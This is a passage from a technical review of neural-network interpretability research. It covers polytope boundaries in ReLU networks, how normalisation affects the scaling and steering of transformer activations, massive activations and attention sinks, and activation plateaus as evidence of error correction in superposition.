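Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, gave their untrained networks small random biases, with a variance of $10^{-6}$, to avoid the same collapse, which happens when all biases are zero. They then counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random training image, in networks that classify handwritten digits. The count started close to one per neuron and stayed near that during training. This is expected for first-layer neurons, because a flat boundary crosses a line once unless the two are parallel. The number of boundaries along such a line is therefore nearly fixed, and training mainly affects where they lie and how much the map changes at each one.

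Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance to the nearest boundary from training images, test images and random points with the same average and variance as the images. The distance was similar for all three, usually between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. Crossing a single boundary is therefore far too common to mark the limit of a direction's meaning. The distance to the nearest boundary also would not have separated images of digits from noise in these networks.

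### Class changes where boundaries are sparse

Black and colleagues suggested that large activations can move a long way even when the map changes little, and the algebra supports this. Within a polytope, each class score along a ray is a straight line in $c$. With $K$ classes, the predicted class can therefore change up to $K - 1$ times before any neuron switches, each time to a class whose score has a greater slope. A classifier with 1,000 classes could change its prediction up to 999 times within a single polytope. Scaling an activation to five times its original length moves it by four times that length, which leaves plenty of room for these lines to cross.

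A low density can also hide many crossings. In the model above, with the peak at half the original scale, the switches along a ray are distributed as follows:

| Multiple of the original activation | Density relative to the peak | Share of switches up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 16% |
| 1 | 53% | 48% |
| 2 | 16% | 72% |
| 5 | 3% | 89% |

Between one and five times the original scale, the density falls to 3% of its peak, yet 41% of all the switches happen in that range. The argument's premises are about the total number of boundaries an activation has crossed, but Black and colleagues tested a prediction about how dense the boundaries are at one place. An activation could gradually leave its range by crossing sparse boundaries over a long distance, and a plot of local density would show nothing unusual where its class changes.

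One could separate these two explanations by fixing every neuron in the state it has at the original activation and then scaling that activation. If the class still changed at the same scales, crossing the boundaries would not have caused the changes. If the changes disappeared or moved to other scales, the accumulated switches in neuron state would have contributed to them.

There is also reason to expect fewer boundaries outside the range of a network's training data. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 ReLU neurons to compute $x^2$ from between 5 and 150 data points. With more data, the number of breakpoints the networks used rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the breakpoints were better placed within the range of the data. Breakpoints outside that range would not reduce the training error, which fits the finding of Xu and colleagues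 that ReLU networks soon become almost linear there. An activation that rises above its usual range would then enter a region with few boundaries.

### Whether many boundaries mean a large change

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested the premise that many boundaries mean a large change. Their algorithm moves along a line in the input space by computing the distance to each neuron's next switch, stepping just past the nearest one, and repeating. It finds every region along the line above a tiny minimum size, whereas sampling at equal intervals can miss small ones.

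They applied it to 1,024 closed paths, each joining a training image to shifted copies of itself. Along each path, they compared the density of regions with absolute deviation, their term for the total gap between the network's output and a straight line between its outputs at the ends of each segment. If boundaries were a good guide to how much the function bends, paths with more boundaries should have had larger deviations. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two measures ordered the paths identically, was between −0.15 and 0.27 across all the networks they trained.

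The measures also gave conflicting results about which networks were more nonlinear. When Gamba and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly changed labels, which require a more irregular function, the deviation rose on almost every path. But in an eight-layer VGG-type network, the density fell on almost every path. When they widened a ResNet-18, the density kept rising, while the deviation peaked once the network was just wide enough to memorise its noisy training labels and then declined.

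Gamba and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring regions in large networks can have nearly the same map. Experiments on activation plateaus, covered later, are consistent with this, as they found stable regions much larger than single polytopes. Gamba and colleagues measured along paths that stayed close to real images, so their results don't show what happens when someone scales a hidden activation tenfold. But Black and colleagues' argument depends on a general link between the number of boundaries and the change in the map, and Gamba and colleagues found that link to be weak even on familiar inputs.

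### A scaling experiment that crosses no boundaries

Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, reports that scaling a network's hidden values hardly affects its accuracy. He trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then multiplied the hidden values by a constant and measured accuracy on the training images over 20 runs. A ReLU network scored 98.3% at both its normal scale and ten times that scale, 98.1% at a tenth, 97.3% at a twentieth, and 75.3% at a hundredth. Networks that used the absolute value instead of ReLU were less affected, scoring 94.8% at a hundredth.

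At first sight this contradicts the InceptionV1 results, but the two experiments scaled different things. Oursland multiplied each neuron's total after adding the bias and before applying the ReLU. A positive constant can't change the sign of that total, so no hidden neuron switches. If $a$ is the vector of hidden outputs, the final scores become

$$c\,Ua + r,$$

where $U$ and $r$ are the weights and biases of the output layer. Those last biases are the only remaining source of dependence on scale. They count for less at ten times the usual scale, and the unchanged accuracy there suggests that the network barely needed them. At a hundredth they count for far more, and about a quarter of the images end up in the wrong class.

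The experiment therefore does not test what happens when a scaled activation meets the thresholds of further layers. It does show that a network can fail at small scales without the activation crossing any polytope boundary. Sparse boundaries therefore do not guarantee stable meaning at small scales either, even though Black and colleagues thought boundaries worked best there.

Oursland also shifted the hidden values, which has a similar effect to changing the neurons' biases. The ReLU network was much more sensitive to this than to scaling. Its accuracy stayed near normal for shifts between −3% and +2% of a neuron's range, but fell to 81.6% at +25% and 32.5% at +50%. He reads the contrast as evidence that networks measure distances from learned boundaries rather than the intensity of features, and considers whether the normalisation in the softmax could have masked an effect of scaling.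 The algebra explains the contrast more directly, since a shift can switch hidden neurons on or off and a change of scale at that point in the network can't. Oursland notes that researchers lack an agreed definition of an intensity feature, so his results don't rule such features out.

### From whole vectors to feature directions

The peak that Black and colleagues found in noise directions limits what they can claim about any particular feature. A random noise direction represents nothing in the input, so it has no meaning to lose by crossing the shell. If the density peaks in the same way along noise directions and image activations, the peak is a property of the whole layer. To show that a feature has its own limit, one would need to find that its peak differs from those of random directions of the same length, and that the difference predicts where the feature's interpretation fails.

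The experiments also scaled whole activation vectors, which crosses different polytope boundaries from scaling one feature alone. The results for scaled images therefore don't show the range over which the projection on any single direction is valid.

Their work on the language model GPT-2 small came closer to testing individual directions. They took activations from one layer, reduced them to spline codes and grouped similar codes together. Separately, they extracted 64 directions from the raw activations with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that rebuilds data from a small set of non-negative parts. The activations closest in angle to a direction mostly belonged to groups with one meaning, although a strong version of their theory implies that even these directions should cross many boundaries and change meaning with length. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions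 keep a coherent meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. The result suggests that a direction can cross many boundaries and still mean the same thing within the range of lengths that ordinary text produces. It does not cover other lengths, and a transformer's normalisation makes the role of length harder to interpret.

Comparing the maps themselves may be more promising than counting the boundaries between them. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for features in a summary of the local map called its centroid, which is the sum of the rows of the matrix $V$. They argue that activations can line up along a direction that the rest of the network ignores, whereas centroids come from the computation that follows. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the centroids of images with two different textures separated along distinct directions.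 Researchers can compute centroids for any differentiable network, so the method also extends approximately to transformers.

Walker and colleagues developed this method to find features, but it could also be used to locate limits of scale, by following a centroid along a scaled activation and seeing where it changes direction. A boundary that barely alters the map would then have little effect on the result, which answers the objection from Gamba and colleagues. However, the centroid leaves out the constant $r$. In the two-feature example, it stays at $A + 5B$ from $s = 1.67$ onwards, so it would miss the change of prediction at $s = 4$.

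## What scale means in a transformer that normalises its activations

When Black and colleagues scaled an activation in InceptionV1, the next layer received the longer vector. A transformer's layers normalise the residual stream before reading it, so lengthening the whole vector doesn't affect the next computation. But the vector's size still matters relative to what later layers add to it, and so does the size of one component relative to the rest.

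### The normalisation formulas

Each transformer block has two sublayers, each with its own normalisation step. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each token separately. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W$ to get the logits, its scores for each possible next token.

The two common methods are RMSNorm and LayerNorm. For a token whose vector $h$ has $d$ numbers, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write RMSNorm as

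$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} \odot \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned vector and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. Before the multiplication by $\gamma$, the result always has length $\sqrt{d}$. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the $d$ numbers first and adds a learned vector $\beta$ at the end:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Ph}{\|Ph\|} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad P = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

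Here $P$ is the matrix that subtracts the average, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If we replace $h$ with $ch$ for a positive $c$, then $c$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. With RMSNorm and $\gamma$ set to ones, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, so rescaling changes the output only for extremely short vectors.

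The sublayers still have biases, but the length of their input now hardly varies. An increase in the stream's length alone therefore can't cause the failure described earlier, in which a growing activation overwhelms fixed thresholds. Adding the same amount to all $d$ numbers also has no effect on LayerNorm's output, because $P$ removes the component in that direction.

### The objection from LayerNorm

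In the comments on Black and colleagues' article, a reader objected that training with normalisation should favour features that are directions over features that are polytopes. Rescaling a vector preserves its direction but can move it into a different polytope, which would destroy a feature defined by the original polytope. This would be hard for the network to control, because the rescaling factor depends on everything the vector represents.

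Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable, but that each layer is still nonlinear even if LayerNorm creates a bias towards directions, so an explanation has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere. He conceded that he and his co-authors had not thought much about LayerNorm, and said it would be good to know whether the effect is real and strong enough to let researchers ignore polytopes. The reader answered that the directions view requires only that directions are meaningful between nonlinear steps, not that the network is linear. Any ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its activation space into polytopes, so the existence of polytopes doesn't show that they are a useful unit of meaning.

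As described earlier, some directions in GPT-2 small kept a coherent meaning across many polytopes, which is what we would expect if the objection is right. But we can't tell whether normalisation was the cause without comparing GPT-2 small to a similar model trained without normalisation.

A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, makes the stronger claim that every direction is monosemantic, meaning that an MLP layer applies the same affine map to every vector along it. LayerNorm sends all these vectors to a single point on a sphere. The neurons' boundaries cut the sphere into patches, and the layer applies one affine map within each patch. If the stream had three dimensions, the sphere would be a circle and the patches would be arcs.

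This argument holds for the whole vector but establishes little about individual features. A reader pointed out that it covers only an activation consisting of a single direction, since other features can push the normalised vector into a different patch. The post's author agreed. Researchers can safely increase a direction's magnitude only if they increase everything else in the vector by the same factor. The post had concluded, without this condition, that they need not worry about the direction ending up in another polytope.

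### Scaling the whole stream

Even then, the rest of the model is not invariant to scale. A sublayer receives the same normalised input from $ch$ as from $h$, so it adds the same output to the residual stream, but the stream is $c$ times as long. If the stream has length 10, adding a vector of length 2 at right angles turns it by 11°. The same addition would turn a stream of length 100 by only 1.1° and a stream of length 1 by 63°. The next sublayer therefore receives a different direction in each case.

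The effect has an exact form. Let $F_k$ be what sublayer $k$ adds, so that $h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(h_k)$. Multiply every token's stream by $c$ at one layer and write $g_k$ for each later stream divided by $c$. Since $F_k(cg) = F_k(g)$,

$$g_{k+1} = g_k + \tfrac{1}{c}\,F_k(g_k).$$

Dividing the stream by $c$ doesn't affect what the sublayers or the unembedding read, so scaling the stream by ten has the same effect as dividing the output of every later sublayer by ten. In the ReLU networks discussed earlier, it had the same effect as dividing the later biases by ten. As $c$ grows, the later sublayers contribute less and the logits approach $W\,\mathrm{LN}(h)$, where LN stands for either kind of normalisation. This is the prediction the model would make without the remaining layers. When $c$ is very small, the next sublayer still reads $h$ correctly, but its output dominates the stream, and whatever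 it didn't copy from $h$ is mostly lost.

*Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* reports that the length of the residual stream vector in GPT2-XL grows by an average factor of about 1.045 per layer, or about eightfold over the model's 48 layers. If an early layer writes a feature once and no later layer reinforces or removes it, the feature's share of the vector falls to about an eighth of its initial value. The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it hard to cancel an old feature but easy to overshadow it by writing new ones 4.5% larger.

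### Enlarging one component

Researchers who steer a model usually enlarge one component of the stream and leave the others alone. Suppose a feature has a projection of 5 and the rest of the vector, at right angles to it, has length 10. The whole vector has length $\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2} \approx 11.2$, so after normalisation to unit length, the rest has length $10/11.2 = 0.89$. If we raise the feature to 50, the whole vector's length before normalisation becomes 51, and the normalised length of the rest falls to 0.20.

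| Projection on the feature | Length of the vector | Feature's share after normalisation | Share of the rest | Angle from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 50 | 51.0 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 79° |
| 100 | 100.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 84° |

Increasing the feature from 5 to 50 makes it ten times as large in the stream, but after normalisation the next sublayer receives it at only 2.2 times its former strength, and no further increase can raise this above 2.24 times. The sublayer also receives every other feature at less than a quarter of its former strength, although those features did not change in the stream. The increase from 5 to 50 turns the vector by 52°, while adding another 50 turns it by less than 6°.

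A feature's upper limit therefore has a different cause here than in a ReLU network without normalisation. Suppose another feature contributes 4 to the rest of the vector, and its detector responds only when that feature's share exceeds 0.2. The share starts at 0.36 and falls to 0.2 when the vector's length reaches 20, which happens when the enlarged component is $\sqrt{20^2 - 10^2} \approx 17.3$. Beyond that, the detector outputs zero even though its feature is still present.

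Normalisation does, however, limit the interference that causes false detections. In the earlier two-feature example, feature A added interference of 0.3 per unit, so a large enough A could set off detector B at any threshold. After normalisation, A alone can add at most 0.3 to B's share, so a threshold above 0.3 prevents the false detection at every scale. With a lower threshold, A can still set off B as it takes up more of the vector.

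Researchers who trace a model's output back to its components often treat normalisation as linear, holding the divisor at the value it had for the original input. In the example, this approximation predicts a tenfold rise in the feature's reading and no change in the others. It is reasonable for small changes but badly wrong for one this large. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* explains that normalisation preserves a vector's direction but bends lines and planes, including polytope boundaries. It adds that an MLP with LayerNorm as its activation function can learn to classify MNIST digits.

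Removing normalisation might help separate its effects from those of the sublayers. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm layer from every GPT-2 model with only a small loss in performance. Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.03 in GPT-2 XL. One could enlarge the same feature in both versions and test whether this causes false detections in the version without LayerNorm and missed detections in the original. This wouldn't settle whether normalisation makes training favour directions, because these models learned their features with LayerNorm in place.

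### The limit of very strong steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens when the added component grows without bound. A researcher adds $\alpha v$ to every token's stream at some layer, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The residual connections carry $\alpha v$ to the end of the model unchanged, so the final stream is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha),$$

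where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later sublayers add. These sublayers respond to the steering, so $R$ depends on $\alpha$, but they read only normalised vectors. Their inputs therefore stay within a bounded set and so do their outputs, however large $\alpha$ becomes. Since normalisation ignores a positive factor, we can divide the whole stream by $\alpha$ without changing the logits:

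$$W\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(v + \frac{h + R(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; W\,\mathrm{LN}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

The prompt affects only $h$ and $R$, and their contribution shrinks to zero as the strength grows, so the model approaches the same next-token probabilities after every prompt. For large negative strengths, the limit is $W\,\mathrm{LN}(-v)$. The proof requires $v$ to be nonzero and, with LayerNorm, not a multiple of the vector of ones. In the paper's tests, the damage to the model's predictions did level off at large strengths.

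In a ReLU network with biases, a large enough $\alpha v$ would also determine the predicted class, whatever the original activation was. But the network's scores keep growing with $\alpha$, so its confidence usually approaches 100%, whereas the transformer's logits settle at finite values and its probabilities can stay spread over many tokens. The ReLU network's prediction also depends on what its later layers compute from $v$, while in the transformer the output of those layers becomes negligible and the unembedding acts directly on $v$.

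The tokens a vector favours when it is projected directly onto the vocabulary may not match the concept it represented at the layer where it was found. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, applied the final normalisation and unembedding to several steering vectors for surprise in Gemma-2-9B. The three highest-scoring tokens were "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly" for the vector from their own method, but "disappeared", "murdered" and "washable" for one built with principal component analysis from the same layer. They note that this projection does not directly measure how steering changes token probabilities. By the limit above, though, it gives the ranking that the model would approach as steering strength grows without bound. Two directions for the same concept can therefore have similar effects at moderate strengths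 but favour very different tokens at extreme ones.

The theorem doesn't give the steering strength needed to get close to the limit. If $v$ is at right angles to the rest of the final stream, reducing the rest to a share of 0.1 takes an added vector about ten times as long as the rest. The rest is measured at the end of the model, where the stream is usually longer than in earlier layers. At GPT2-XL's average growth rate, the stream nearly triples in length over the last 24 layers. A vector twice as long as the stream at the middle layer would therefore be shorter than the rest at the end, assuming the later layers added as much as usual.

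### Comparing steering strengths

A coefficient of 5 can therefore be a large intervention in one model and a negligible one in another, or at a different layer of the same model. Yao and colleagues show that the coefficient's meaning also differs between the usual methods. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of two contrasting prompts and multiplies the difference by a coefficient, without first scaling it to a standard length. If one pair of prompts gives a difference of length 3 and another a difference of length 12, a coefficient of 2 moves the stream by 6 in the first case and 24 in the second. Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs, gives its vectors the same length across behaviours but not across layers.

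Xenos and colleagues instead express strength as a fraction of the stream's own length at each token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. They adopted this convention because they were comparing three models, and a fixed amount might be trivial in one and overwhelming in another. For a vector at right angles to the stream, the formula fixes how far the stream turns. A relative strength of 0.5 turns it by 27° and leaves the original content with a share of 0.89. A strength of 1 turns it by 45° and leaves 0.71. They tested strengths between 0 and 1. The jump from 5 to 50 in the earlier example adds 45 to a vector of length 11.2, which is a relative strength of 4.

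Two interventions with the same relative strength are geometrically comparable, but one can be much more unusual than the other. Suppose the stream has length 100 and we add 10 along a direction. If activations on ordinary text have a standard deviation of 10 along that direction, we have moved the activation by one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. If the standard deviation is 0.5, we have moved it by twenty. Yao and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Li and colleagues that accounts for this by multiplying a unit direction by the standard deviation of activations along it. A study of validity ranges should ideally report both the relative strength, which determines how much the rest of the vector shrinks, and the number of standard deviations, which shows how far the feature is from its usual values.

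### Massive activations

Some of a language model's largest activations occur on ordinary text, where values in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream can exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude at a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) credits the standard description to Sun and colleagues, who found in 2024 that these values are nearly constant and occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops.

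*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) traces them to the MLP in layer 2 of a speech-recognition model based on Llama 3.2-3B. That MLP passes one set of values through an activation function that suppresses negative inputs, then multiplies the result by a second set. For the affected tokens, a fixed group of the function's inputs is large and positive, so these values pass through and the multiplication makes them larger still. The same inputs are negative for other tokens, so the function mostly suppresses them.

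Normalisation then turns these tokens into near-constants, as in the 5-to-50 example. If one dimension holds 1,000 and the rest of the vector has length 10, the rest has a share of 0.01 after normalisation. Two such tokens with different content would differ in direction by at most about 1.1°. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) argues that this is how massive activations make attention sinks possible. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the model's attention although it contributes little information. Because attention weights must add up to one, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it, and a constant vector is a harmless place. Sun and colleagues described massive activations as biases for attention. When they gave a model explicit bias parameters for this purpose, the massive activations did not form.

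Newer evidence suggests that they also affect training. The derivative of RMSNorm, leaving $\gamma$ aside, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\left(I - \hat{h}\hat{h}^\top\right),$$

where $\hat{h}$ is $h$ divided by its length. The factor in brackets removes changes along $h$, which is the scale invariance again. The factor in front shrinks every other change in proportion to the vector's length, including the gradients that flow backwards through the network during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports that attention sinks concentrate gradients on the first token, and proposes that the model learns massive activations there to dampen them. Its test was a training change called V-scale, which weakens the gradients that flow through the values attention copies from each token. V-scale greatly reduced massive activations but left the attention sinks in place, and so did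 a control that altered only the backward pass.

This result is evidence that a model doesn't need massive activations to have attention sinks. Ordinary models do have massive activations, however, and may still use them to create their sinks.

A large constant can also bring back some of the scale information that normalisation removes. If a dimension always holds 5, its normalised value is 0.45 when the rest of the vector has length 10, but 0.24 when the rest has length 20. A later layer can therefore use this value to infer the length of the rest. The reader who raised the LayerNorm objection suspected that GPT-2 has a direction that works this way, and compared it to a flaw in the image generator StyleGAN, whose images contained blobs like water droplets. StyleGAN's developers suggested that the generator produced a strong local spike to dominate the normalisation statistics and so control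 the scale of everything else. The droplets disappeared when they removed the normalisation step. If language models do something similar, normalisation discourages features that depend on scale less than the reader assumed in the objection.

Massive activations also make vector length a poor way to detect abnormal activations unless the limit is adjusted for the token and layer. A limit high enough to allow the first token's usual length would miss almost any abnormal activation elsewhere, while a limit based on other tokens would flag the first token of every prompt. Setting steering strength relative to vector length causes a similar problem. If a token's vector is a hundred times as long as an ordinary token's, a relative strength of 0.5 adds a vector fifty times as long as the ordinary one.

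## Activation plateaus: how far an activation can move before the output changes

The limits discussed so far came from a network's thresholds, its polytope boundaries or the lengths of its vectors. Another way to define a limit is to measure how far an activation can move from its normal value before the later layers respond. In language models, it can often move a long way with little effect. Researchers call the region where this happens an activation plateau.

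### How researchers measure a plateau

In a typical experiment, researchers run ordinary text through the model and record the residual stream at the last token in an early layer. They move this vector slightly in a chosen direction, put it back and run the remaining layers. Then they measure how much the result differs from the original run, and repeat with larger moves. On a graph of this difference against the size of the move, the plateau is the nearly flat stretch at the start, and its edge is where the curve turns steeply upwards.

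The move can follow a straight line, which usually changes the vector's length, or an arc, which doesn't. On an arc, turning an activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \; a + \sin\alpha \; \|a\| \, \hat{d}_\perp,$$

where $\hat{d}_\perp$ is the part of the direction at right angles to $a$, scaled to length 1.

Researchers usually measure the response as the distance between late-layer activations, or as the KL divergence, which compares the two runs' probabilities for the next token. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the KL divergence traced a plateau-like curve even when they perturbed the final layer, where no further layers remain to absorb the change. One reason is that for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the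 logits, so a tenth of the change produces only a hundredth of the divergence. The distance measure doesn't have this problem. On that measure, the response rose in a straight line before the jump, with a slope that varied between runs, so the response within a plateau is weak but not zero.

### Why computing in superposition requires error correction

The interest in plateaus came from a theory about superposition. If a network only stores features in superposition, a threshold at the end can remove the interference. If it also computes with them, each layer works from slightly wrong readings and passes its errors on. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute logical functions of features that are either present (1) or absent (0). One neuron can compute "both are present" as

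$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

For inputs of 1 and 0, the neuron should return 0. If interference raises both readings by 0.01, it returns 0.02. If this happens in every layer, the error doubles each time and reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is closer to 1 ("present") than to 0 ("absent").

Hänni and colleagues therefore require every reading to stay within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the true value on every input, and add layers that correct errors. With these, they show that a network of width $d$ can emulate sparse logical circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and of any polynomial depth. A simple correcting step, though not their construction, is

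$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5).$$

The function $g$ returns 0 for any reading below 0.25 and 1 for any reading above 0.75. Between those values, it doubles any change in the reading. The two flat parts are plateaus, and the slope is the boundary between them. The plateaus need to be wider than the usual interference. In the model from *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), interference is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ when $k$ features are active in $d$ dimensions. With 20 active features and 2,000 dimensions, that is about 0.1, which $g$ would remove.

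The theory also predicts that a network with error correction should respond to short pushes along feature directions but hardly respond to long pushes in random directions. A push of length $L$ along one feature direction changes that feature's reading by $L$. If we split the push evenly between two features at right angles, each reading changes by $0.71L$, so the push must be 41% longer to take either one past its threshold. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a push of length $L$ in a random direction changes a typical reading by about $0.04L$.

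### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested both predictions on GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). When they turned a real activation in a random direction, the output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them.

They had no feature directions with which to test the prediction about directions, so they used the direction from one real activation to another. Moving in this direction changed the output sooner than moving towards a random vector. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that moving towards a target also removes the original activation, so that halfway there everything in the original is at half strength. They instead used differences between two unrelated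 activations. In a test on about two million tokens, these differences had hardly more effect than differences between random vectors with the same covariance. Heimersheim added a note to the 2024 report saying he had become less confident in its result on directions.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested directions from sparse autoencoders. These directions always had more effect than uniformly random ones, but only some autoencoders produced directions that had more effect than the differences between covariance-matched vectors. This was more likely for autoencoders that used fewer directions per activation.

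A reader of the 2024 report argued that superposition isn't needed to explain its results. Similar inputs produce slightly different activations, so a model that answers them correctly has to give similar outputs across the whole neighbourhood. It doesn't have to be stable around vectors it never encounters. And if it reads features by projection, a random direction will be nearly orthogonal to every direction it reads.

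Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should ignore small changes but not how it does. He agreed that the mechanism need not involve superposition, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results. In a quick test that perturbed a late layer instead of an early one, the difference between real and random activations disappeared. This supports his view that the intervening layers produce the plateaus, but it doesn't show why they do.

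### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, and moved from $A$ to $B$ in 50 even steps along the line $A + \alpha(B - A)$. At each step they measured how far the final activation was from its value at $A$. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" and "in", the final activation stayed close to its value at $A$, jumped, and then stayed close to its value at $B$. For prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate.

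They concluded that the space consists of stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that prompts with similar meanings share a region. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the curves of untrained models were nearly straight. They report similar results for several other model families, but not for Gemma.

There is stronger evidence that these regions exist than that they correspond to meaning. In a larger analysis, the prompt pairs without a jump consistently ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the activation at the last token may still mostly represent that token, so the regions could reflect the current word more than the meaning of the prompt. Any sufficiently short path should also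 produce a steady change, whether or not the space has regions.

Stable regions are much larger than polytopes. The path between two prompts usually crossed one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. Janiak and colleagues call this count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it covers one layer and compares only the endpoints. Gamba and colleagues likewise found that crossing many polytope boundaries need not change the function much.

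In later experiments on GPT-2 Large, plateaus built up gradually, becoming flatter and their edges steeper with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. For example, if each layer shrank a small deviation by 10%, only about 4% would be left after 30 layers. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path made the plateaus vanish, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Polytope density rose moderately at the edges of plateaus, so neuron switches may help locate these edges even though most switches have little effect.

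Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs. Normalisation doesn't seem essential, since GPT-2 Large gave almost the same curves after fine-tuning had removed its LayerNorm layers. However, its MLPs may have taken over some of LayerNorm's function.

### Feature-specific error correction

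Plateaus alone don't show that a network treats feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether it does by comparing feature directions with mixtures of two feature directions. If each feature has its own threshold, an activation should have to move further along a mixture than along a pure feature direction before the output changes.

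In their main experiments, they rotated the residual stream activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the two maximum responses. The angle therefore marks a point well into the rise, after the flat stretch has ended.

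They made the two directions orthogonal to each other and to the activation, then combined them as

$$\hat{d}(\varphi) = \cos\varphi \; \hat{d}_1 + \sin\varphi \; \hat{d}_2.$$

At $\varphi = 0°$ this is the first direction, at 90° the second, and at 45° an even mixture. They modelled the response to a displacement $v$ as an increasing function of $\sum_i w_i\,|\hat{f}_i \cdot v|^p$, where $\hat{f}_i$ are the privileged directions, $w_i$ says how sensitive the network is to each, and $p$ is the exponent to be found. If the pure directions break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the breaking angle $\alpha$ of each mixture satisfies

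$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

This is the equation of a superellipse. For $p = 2$ the curve is an ellipse, and as $p$ increases it bulges towards a rectangle, which would mean that each direction had a fully independent threshold. When both pure directions break at the same angle, the formula for an even mixture simplifies to $\sin\alpha = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}\sin\alpha_1$, which gives these values:

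| $p$ | Extra push needed for an even mixture | Its breaking angle if each pure direction breaks at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 4.6% | 31.5° |
| 3 | 12% | 34.1° |
| Unlimited | 41% | 45.0° |

With $p = 2$, the sum for an even mixture is the average of the sums for the two pure directions, so a mixture can't be less sensitive than both. The sum is also a quadratic form, which has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the stream has dimensions. If there are more feature directions than dimensions, the sum therefore can't be higher along every feature direction than along all the directions between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue from this that error correction in superposition requires $p$ above 2.

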